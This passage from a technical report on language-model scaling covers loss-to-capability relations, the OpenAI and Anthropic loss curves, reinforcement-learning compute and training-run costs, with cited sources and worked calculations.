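The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used for pretraining and the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two large public corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two families followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models looked much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama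 models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. The C4 models had probably read little code and so predicted it badly, which doesn't measure how well they understand a conversation.

The choice of pretraining text can also prevent a model from learning a task. The Apple team's main mixture was 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, the law fitted about as well on eight benchmarks, but code and maths scores stayed at the level of guessing throughout that compute range.

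The testing procedure can affect how closely scores appear to follow loss, too. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a 2025 study of pretraining data. On CommonsenseQA, scores both rose and fell as loss changed in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference between the studies was the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend is visible over the wider range in the first. Some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found may therefore disappear with better experiments, as they acknowledge.

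Several earlier studies, which Lourie and colleagues cite, found that models with different sizes and token counts tend to have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that scores on each benchmark followed a single curve against loss, even when the training text was repeated or paraphrased. If that holds, a lab can replace a run with any other run that has the same loss and expect the same scores. But this doesn't make scores at a lower loss easy to predict. If two models both fail a task at a loss of 2.4, their results may not be enough to tell whether models start to succeed at 2.3 or at 1.9.

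Average performance across tasks is much easier to predict than performance on a single task. Krajewski and colleagues note that in the 2024 study that found 18 of 46 tasks predictable, the error averaged over tasks fell almost in a straight line with loss on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI likewise found for GPT-4 that a smooth overall trend on a single benchmark can hide individual problems on which larger models do worse. Researchers broadly agree that, for one recipe and one mixture of text, lower loss goes with better average performance. They disagree on how often performance on a single task can be forecast, and almost all the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now sell.

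Losses aren't on a common scale when the training text differs, so Patel and Han had to compare corpora by benchmark scores, which are noisier. Apple's fits don't cover mixture-of-experts models, other optimizers or anything after pretraining, so each of those would need its own constants.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for much larger OpenAI models to argue that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The argument relies on a correspondence between loss and ability, which the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) describes in stages. Fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99, with GPT-3.5, and useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, with GPT-4. Below 0.8, models became transformative in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics,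 and at about 0.76 they began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 that nobody yet knows how to test for.

The stages were described in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A lab could have used OpenAI's curve to forecast a loss of 0.76 without knowing that a model with that loss would produce new mathematics.

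On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. The reply also includes scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different test texts, so losses are comparable only within a company.

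| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
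| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Overall, models with lower loss have a higher index at both companies, but neighbouring models often don't follow this pattern. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by 10.5 points. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of this, and it is the first of three drawbacks Kaplan identifies in using loss to limit AI development. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

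Another drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or leaving the test text in a format the model hasn't seen. A capability index is harder to understate because customers would notice a weaker product. Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. These last two objections concern limits and have little bearing on a lab that measures its own models honestly to plan its next run.

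According to 杨, Pachocki also concedes that developers test on different texts, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to practical tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning raises performance without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz infers from the OpenAI curve that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, because GPT-5.2's loss was hardly below GPT-4's.

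机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, so a run's total compute is far less informative about a model than its loss. A law like Apple's still works within one recipe, but each improvement to the recipe changes A, and perhaps α, so the lab has to fit them again.

A given drop in loss may not always bring the same gain in ability either. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss fell faster from early 2026, but the capability index didn't speed up to match. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster fall is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR suggested another explanation on 5 December, that models differ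 in how well they use many output tokens. Pretraining loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while many tasks in the index require long chains of tokens. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If it is right, forecasting scores on long tasks requires a measure of that skill as well as the loss.

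## Reinforcement learning as a second source of training tokens

After pretraining, reinforcement learning trains a model on text that it generates itself. A lab gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The model makes several attempts at each task, the program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. These attempts add to the tokens the model processes, but they aren't part of any corpus, so neither the dataset size nor the reported number of pretraining tokens includes them.

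GRPO, a common algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, compares several answers to the same question, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, and the update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them.

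### Eight operations per parameter per token

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N, as in pretraining. The compute for both stages is therefore

C ≈ 6ND + 8N × D_RL

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and D_RL is the number of tokens the model generates for reinforcement learning. The two stages take equal compute when D_RL is three quarters of D, whatever the model's size.

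The 8N assumes that the lab trains once on every attempt. An attempt that the lab discards takes only 2N per token. Some labs use another language model to score attempts, which adds to the total. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares ways to spend a fixed budget and includes the compute for scoring. Long attempts also need more compute for attention. *Forge V2.0* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes reinforcement learning for a 3-trillion-parameter model with a context of 1 million tokens. At that length, ordinary attention would take several times as much compute as everything else, so developers need kinds of attention that use less.

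An experiment at Berkeley supplies numbers for an example. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt:

200 × 512 × 16 = 1.64 million attempts

1.64 million × 16,384 = 26.8 billion tokens

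If each problem takes about 100 tokens to state, the whole set is about 5 million tokens, and the model could generate over 5,000 times that much. The table compares the operations with those of two possible pretraining runs for a model of this size.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the attempts | 26.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| Learning from the attempts | the same 26.8 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 |
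| Pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter | 280 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Pretraining on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Reinforcement learning takes at most 3.0 × 10^21 operations, which is 13 percent of the smaller pretraining run and 0.24 percent of the larger one. The true figure is lower because many attempts end before the limit.

Generation takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations. During learning, a chip processes thousands of tokens of a text at once. During generation, it produces each attempt one token at a time and reads the parameters from memory again for every token, so it spends much of its time waiting. If the chips do a tenth as much arithmetic per second while generating as while learning, generation, with a quarter of the operations, takes 77 percent of the time. The whole stage then takes 3.25 times as long as it would if generation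 ran as fast as learning.

### S-shaped curves

The largest controlled study of returns, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team, mostly at Meta, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured the share of successful attempts on 1,000 held-out problems. This pass rate followed

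pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, a run gets 20 percent of the gain at half of C_mid, 80 percent at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid. C is reinforcement-learning compute measured in GPU-hours, not FLOPs, so using the chips more efficiently also improves the curve. For example, running generation and learning continuously on separate chips cut idle time, and the pass rate reached about the same ceiling sooner.

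In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later pass rates closely matched the forecast. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the standard recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

An error of that size in the ceiling matters for the same reason as an error in the loss floor. Suppose a run has a starting pass rate of 0.20, a B of 2 and a target of 0.58. Reaching the target takes 6.2 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.59, 3.6 times if it is 0.61 and 2.8 times if it is 0.63.

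The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Early in the study, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, but this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had improved the rest of the recipe. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

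Cheng and colleagues tested whether the curve has to be S-shaped. They fitted an S-curve to their first 200 steps, and also a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, almost twice the compute, the model trained only on maths followed the simpler law, while a model trained on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average score, but much less reliable for individual coding and planning benchmarks.

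These forecasts all cover gaps of less than threefold in compute. The additive law for pretraining loss held for gaps of up to about twentyfold, so the evidence for reinforcement learning is much weaker.

The measured benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts the model gets at test time. In most of the maths tests by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, it raised both rates, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent for 1,024.

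The best way to use extra compute may also differ between reinforcement learning and pretraining. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that act over many steps, found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.26, while the rest of the extra compute goes to more, and more varied, training data. With ten times the compute, a lab would make the model only 1.8 times larger, compared with about three times under the Chinchilla rule. The study's largest budget was 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, about a fortieth of the upper limit in the Qwen example, so this result may not hold for large runs.

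### Ord's estimates of the return

Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns on additional compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from longer reasoning when the model answers. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at answering time typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Such an increase is practical only when reinforcement learning starts from very little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, used 3.75 percent as much compute for this stage as for pretraining, so a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times the compute of pretraining.

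*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates the two effects on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. With answers of equal length, the trained model scored only 6 percentage points higher than its base model. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning teaching the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer answers cost users more, and they also raise the lab's training cost because longer attempts increase D_RL.

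*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a reason to expect low returns from reinforcement learning. If a task takes over a million tokens and the only feedback is pass or fail, the model gets less than 1 bit of information per million tokens it generates. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, so reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP. The gap is smaller for shorter tasks. Attempts of 16,384 tokens with a 50 percent success rate provide about 61 bits per million tokens, compared with 2 million bits for pretraining at a loss of 2 bits per token.

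Bits measure the amount of feedback, though, not how much it improves the model. One bit showing that a long program works may improve the model far more than a bit about the next word of a web page, and R1-Zero gained a lot from a small amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, describes the data on reinforcement-learning returns as limited and points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

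### How much compute developers spend on it

DeepSeek's figure dates from January 2025, when it released R1. Khatri and colleagues report 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which is 3.75 percent of the 2.664 million GPU-hours used to pretrain V3. That figure is a share of chip time, and the share of operations was probably smaller. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

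According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By 2026, some developers used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports second-hand that Cursor disclosed this about its coding model, Composer 1.5.

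The figures for Beam are more detailed. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, and Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports the company's emphasis on intensive reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, gives the hardware:

| Stage | Nvidia GB300 chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
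|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6,144 | under 4 weeks | under 4.1 million |
| Reinforcement learning, over 100 million attempts | 10,500 | 4 weeks | 7.1 million |

Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 63 percent of the chip time for the two stages. Its share of the operations would be smaller, about a third, if generation ran at a tenth of the speed of learning, as in the earlier example, and pretraining ran at the same speed as learning. Lambert says that on balance reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining, and that much of that compute goes into generating attempts.

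Few developers publish enough to check this. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't say how much of that compute went to each stage.

### Equal pretraining, unequal scores

Two models can have the same parameters, pretraining tokens and pretraining loss and still differ widely at tasks. GPT-4o and o3 may be such a pair, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes or token counts. A cleaner case comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition, which makes coding agents, took Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and gave it more reinforcement learning. The scores are the company's own:

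| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Pretraining was identical, so a formula in N and D alone would predict the same score for both models. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding before Cognition started, so the table understates the full effect of reinforcement learning. Under the Apple team's accuracy law, the same gain on FrontierCode would take about 2.3 times as much pretraining compute if α is 0.2 and 1.5 times as much if α is 0.4, though that law describes models before reinforcement learning.

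Pretraining still matters, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found with chess, where a full set of runs takes little compute. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, on puzzles of medium difficulty, the results followed

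score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in C_RL. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher at equal C_RL, and models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster as C_RL increased. If two models had the same N, D and pretraining loss, but one used 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute, their scores would differ by 2g points.

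This law lets a lab choose how to split its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a chess model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model wasn't worthwhile, because the extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for the missing pretraining. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what the Chinchilla rule gives for the compute left after reinforcement learning.

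The law covers only the part of the S-curve before scores level off, and it failed on easy puzzles that strong models nearly always solved. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion pretraining tokens. They varied only the number of pretraining tokens in that experiment, so it doesn't show how the returns change with the size of a language model.

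## Published training runs: parameters, tokens, compute and money

For commercial-scale models, the main evidence is what developers publish about their own runs, often little more than a parameter count and a token count. The table estimates the compute for seven of these runs as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters. The last column gives a separately published compute count for five of them.

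| Model | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 | |
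| LFM-2.5-1.2B (2026) | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), estimate | 49 billion | roughly 30 trillion | roughly 600 | roughly 9 × 10^24 | |

The figures for GPT-3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 come from their developers, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Qwen3-1.7B is an open model from Alibaba. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* gives the two published counts for Trinity Large and Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B. The last row is calculated from Magic's claim that it matched V4 Pro with a fiftieth of the FLOPs, using about half GPT-3's compute.

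From GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B, parameters rose 2.3 times and tokens 52 times, so compute rose 120 times. On a logarithmic scale, the extra tokens account for 82 percent of that growth. Much of the token increase made up a shortfall, since GPT-3 had processed only about a twelfth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rest came from the larger model, which needs 2.3 times as many tokens at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and from Meta's use of nearly twice the Chinchilla ratio. Meta based its ratio on its own sweep of training runs, which pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. As noted earlier, Czech and colleagues refit the same runs and found a considerably lower optimal token count.

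Compute can rise even when the number of parameters used per token falls. DeepSeek-V3 uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3 but processed 49 times as many tokens, so its run took about ten times the compute. Counting total parameters lowers the high token-to-parameter ratios of the three mixture-of-experts models to 22 for DeepSeek-V3, roughly 19 for V4 Pro and 43 for Trinity Large.

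The number of tokens processed rose 52-fold, but the amount of human-written text behind them rose by less. DatologyAI built its 20-trillion-token corpus entirely from public sources, but its methods include having models reword existing text. FineWeb2, a public web corpus, holds about 3.7 trillion tokens in the 13 non-English languages that DatologyAI studied. More than a quarter of those tokens are Russian, while 39 billion are Bengali.

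### Why small models get so much text

Qwen3-1.7B has a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more operations to train. By the Chinchilla rule, 34 billion tokens would have been enough, but Alibaba trained it on about a thousand times that many.

The usual explanation is the cost of running the model afterwards. In 2024 Nikhil Sardana and others extended the Chinchilla calculation to include it. Reading or writing a token takes one forward pass, about 2N operations, so over a model's lifetime

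total operations = 6ND + 2N × D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens that users put through the model. Parameters appear in both terms and training tokens in only one. A lab that wants a given loss can get it from a small model trained on a lot of text or a larger one trained on less, and the more people use the model, the more the small one saves. Sardana and colleagues concluded that a lab expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

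Under the additive law, the cheapest combination for a fixed loss satisfies

α × A/N^α = (1 + D_use/(3D)) × β × B/D^β

If the model is never used after training, this is the earlier condition for the best split, where 1 percent more parameters lowers the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens. If it is used heavily, the last 1 percent of parameters has to lower the loss by more than the last 1 percent of tokens, because the lab also pays to run those parameters on every token a user sends.

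Suppose a lab wants the loss that the refit of the Chinchilla data gives for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. It expects 10 trillion tokens of use, or a million tokens for each of 10 million people. According to the refit, every model in the table reaches that loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations in training | Operations in use | Total |
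|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.2 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| 5 billion | 0.5 trillion | 100 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 3 billion | 1.7 trillion | 570 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 9.1 × 10^22 |
| 2 billion | 13 trillion | 6,700 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

The best choice is near 3 billion parameters. Training that model takes 2.6 times the compute of training the balanced model, but its total compute over its lifetime is less than half the balanced model's. Shrinking to 2 billion loses most of the saving, because a model that small is close to the lowest loss its size allows, and each further reduction takes an enormous amount of text. The last two rows lie outside DeepMind's sweep, so the exact sizes are not reliable. Counting operations also understates the advantage of small models, since chips run at a lower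 fraction of their peak speed when generating text than when training.

This argument alone doesn't obviously justify 21,000 tokens per parameter. With the refit's constants, 36 trillion tokens would be the right amount for a 1.7-billion-parameter model only if users put about 1.2 quadrillion tokens through it. That estimate extrapolates the scaling law to about 70 times as many tokens as in the data it was fitted to, and Alibaba's text and recipe differ from DeepMind's, but it suggests that there were other reasons for the high ratio too.

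The most likely explanation is memory. A model meant for a phone or laptop has to fit there, so N is fixed before training starts and only the amount of text can increase. By the refit, going from 34 billion to 36 trillion tokens cuts the excess loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.59 to 0.32. A balanced model could reach 0.32 with about 1/34 of the compute, but it would have over 9 billion parameters. A lab that has already collected trillions of tokens for its larger models also pays nothing more for text to train a small one.

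### The largest runs

According to Epoch AI's database, as presented by Our World in Data in December 2026, the compute used to train notable AI models of all kinds has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is about 25 times the compute used for Llama 3 405B and 3,000 times that used for GPT-3. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year.

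Developers increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI found from 38 models that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects training time to stop growing at around nine months per run, which the trend would reach in about 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029).

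The limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a lab needs its model by a fixed date. A run of T years does work in proportion to T, but it has to start T years before the date, with the recipe and chips of that time. If the two together improve by a rate g, the useful work by the deadline is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts the improvement in algorithms at 3-fold a year and in computing per dollar at 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. So g is ln 4.05, about 1.40, and the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With slower progress in algorithms, at the low end of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 6, it would last about a year. The calculation assumes that the lab can't switch to a better recipe halfway through.

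After that, growth has to come from chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs kept growing 4.3-fold a year without lasting longer, each would take a rising share of the world's new chips.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, some with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Kaplan's post on loss, published that day.

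McCandlish's statement covers only "Most of the Claude models we released this year", as quoted by Vladimir Nesov in a reply to backslashN, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks several of those models fell under 10^26, and has cut his guess of their active parameters from about 650 billion to 450 billion. His earlier guesses relied partly on Anthropic's prices. If his new reading is right, his earlier compute estimate was at least three times too high. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also an outside estimate, so it could be wrong too.

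About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute figure. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from this group because it uses less compute or because nobody has a good estimate. Models enter the database for setting records or attracting many users, so a large run that produced a disappointing model is less likely to appear.

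Even complete records would not show what loss or benchmark score a given amount of compute produces, because developers change the recipe as they scale up. In DatologyAI's comparison of multilingual benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter model, trained with 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, beat two public 3-billion-parameter models, SmolLM3 and Granite 4.0, that each used about ten times as much compute. A line fitted through these three models would suggest that more compute makes models worse. Over longer periods, a simple fit usually overstates the effect of compute, because newer models have both more compute and better recipes. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to algorithms. He argues that regulations based on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

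### From FLOPs to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, convert compute into money with

cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's advertised speed that training achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The estimate for Nvidia's H800 assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

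Take a run of 10^26 FLOPs, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour. A chip then does 2.47 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 8.9 × 10^17 an hour. The run needs 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. At the favourable ends of both ranges it costs $120 million, and at the unfavourable ends $560 million. The same assumptions give these rough prices for other runs:

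| Run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 million | $0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 43 million | $85 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimated compute) | 1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

These are prices on one kind of chip, the H800, so they are not what each developer paid. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on older, slower hardware, and chips newer than the H800 would make the GPT-6 Astra run cheaper.

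DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, including the training after pretraining, and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. The formula's estimate is a third higher because DeepSeek's chips did about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second during pretraining, equal to the top of Denain and Wu's range. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. It excludes earlier research and is far below the cost of buying the machines.

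Press uses a simpler rule of about $10^-18 per FLOP, based on a chip that does 3 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $10,000 a year. At that rate, 10^26 FLOPs cost about $100 million. Most of the difference from $225 million comes from the lower chip price, since $10,000 a year is $1.14 an hour and covers mainly the purchase of the chip. Press estimates that other running costs add 50 to 100 percent, which brings the hourly price to between $1.70 and $2.30.

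Reinforcement learning costs more per operation. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, so the figure is very uncertain. If a quarter of the operations in the 10^26 run went to reinforcement learning at 5 percent utilisation, pretraining would cost $170 million and reinforcement learning $280 million, about twice the total for a run with the same FLOP count that was all pretraining. As more of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the FLOP count becomes a worse predictor of cost.

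### Buying or renting, and how fast costs grow

A lab that owns its chips still has them after the run, so what the run costs is the value the chips lose in the meantime. This is the amortised cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72 percent after one year. A chip worth $30,000 then loses about $1.10 for every hour of training:

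30,000 × 0.14 × ln 10 / 8,760 ≈ 1.10

One estimate puts GPT-4's amortised training cost at $40 million including energy, and the cost of buying the hardware at about $800 million. The amortised cost is more useful for understanding the economics of a single model, while a newcomer without a rental contract would have to raise the full hardware cost. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high as the amortised ones, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

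On average, chips make up 44 percent of the amortised hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29 percent and the network between servers 17 percent. Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff pay for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta), GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra (Google). Including shares given to employees, staff pay came to between 29 and 49 percent of the total cost of development. It doesn't depend directly on N or D.

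Across 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out, the amortised cost of training grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4 and predicted that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is $2.1 billion at rental prices. That would be about $1 billion amortised, close to the prediction, if the usual factor of two applies. The amortised figure could easily be half or double that, because the compute and the chips are uncertain.

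Compute grew 4.3-fold a year and cost 2.4-fold, although the two trends cover different models and years. If the trends are comparable, the price of an operation fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate corresponds to chips giving 1.38 times as much computing per dollar each year at a fixed 32-bit precision. Lower-precision arithmetic, which that rate leaves out, probably explains part of the difference.

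### Research spending around the final run

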